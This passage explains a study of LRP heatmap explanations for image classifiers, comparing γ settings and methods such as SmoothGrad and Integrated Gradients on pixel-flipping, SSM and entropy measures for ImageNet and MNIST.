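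The researchers tried different values of γ on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs and on a deliberately deep network for MNIST digits, using 100 images for each. For pixel-flipping, they deleted the top 5% of pixels and filled the gaps based on the surrounding image. They also measured entropy, which is low when a heatmap concentrates its relevance on few pixels.

| Measure | Best γ, ImageNet | Best γ, MNIST |
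|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Intermediate values of γ did best on all three measures, so pixel-flipping does penalise both very noisy heatmaps and very uniform ones. But on ImageNet the best pixel-flipping result came at γ = 0.3, the setting the paper uses to illustrate heatmaps that are very stable but not very sensitive to the class. This fits the explanation above, since pixel-flipping tracks one output and doesn't test whether another class would have received the same heatmap. The paper concludes that pixel-flipping captures the trade-off only partially.

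LRP's rank among other methods also depends on the measure. On ImageNet, with the best settings for each measure, LRP tied with SmoothGrad on pixel-flipping (both 4.81, lower is better), ahead of Integrated Gradients (5.03). On SSM, where higher is better, LRP came last (1.24), behind Integrated Gradients (1.26) and SmoothGrad (1.31).

That doesn't make SSM the better test of faithfulness, because it measures only how the heatmaps relate to each other. Swapping the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" would leave all the singular values unchanged. Pixel-flipping could detect the swap in a photograph of both animals, because deleting the dog would barely lower the network's output for "cat".
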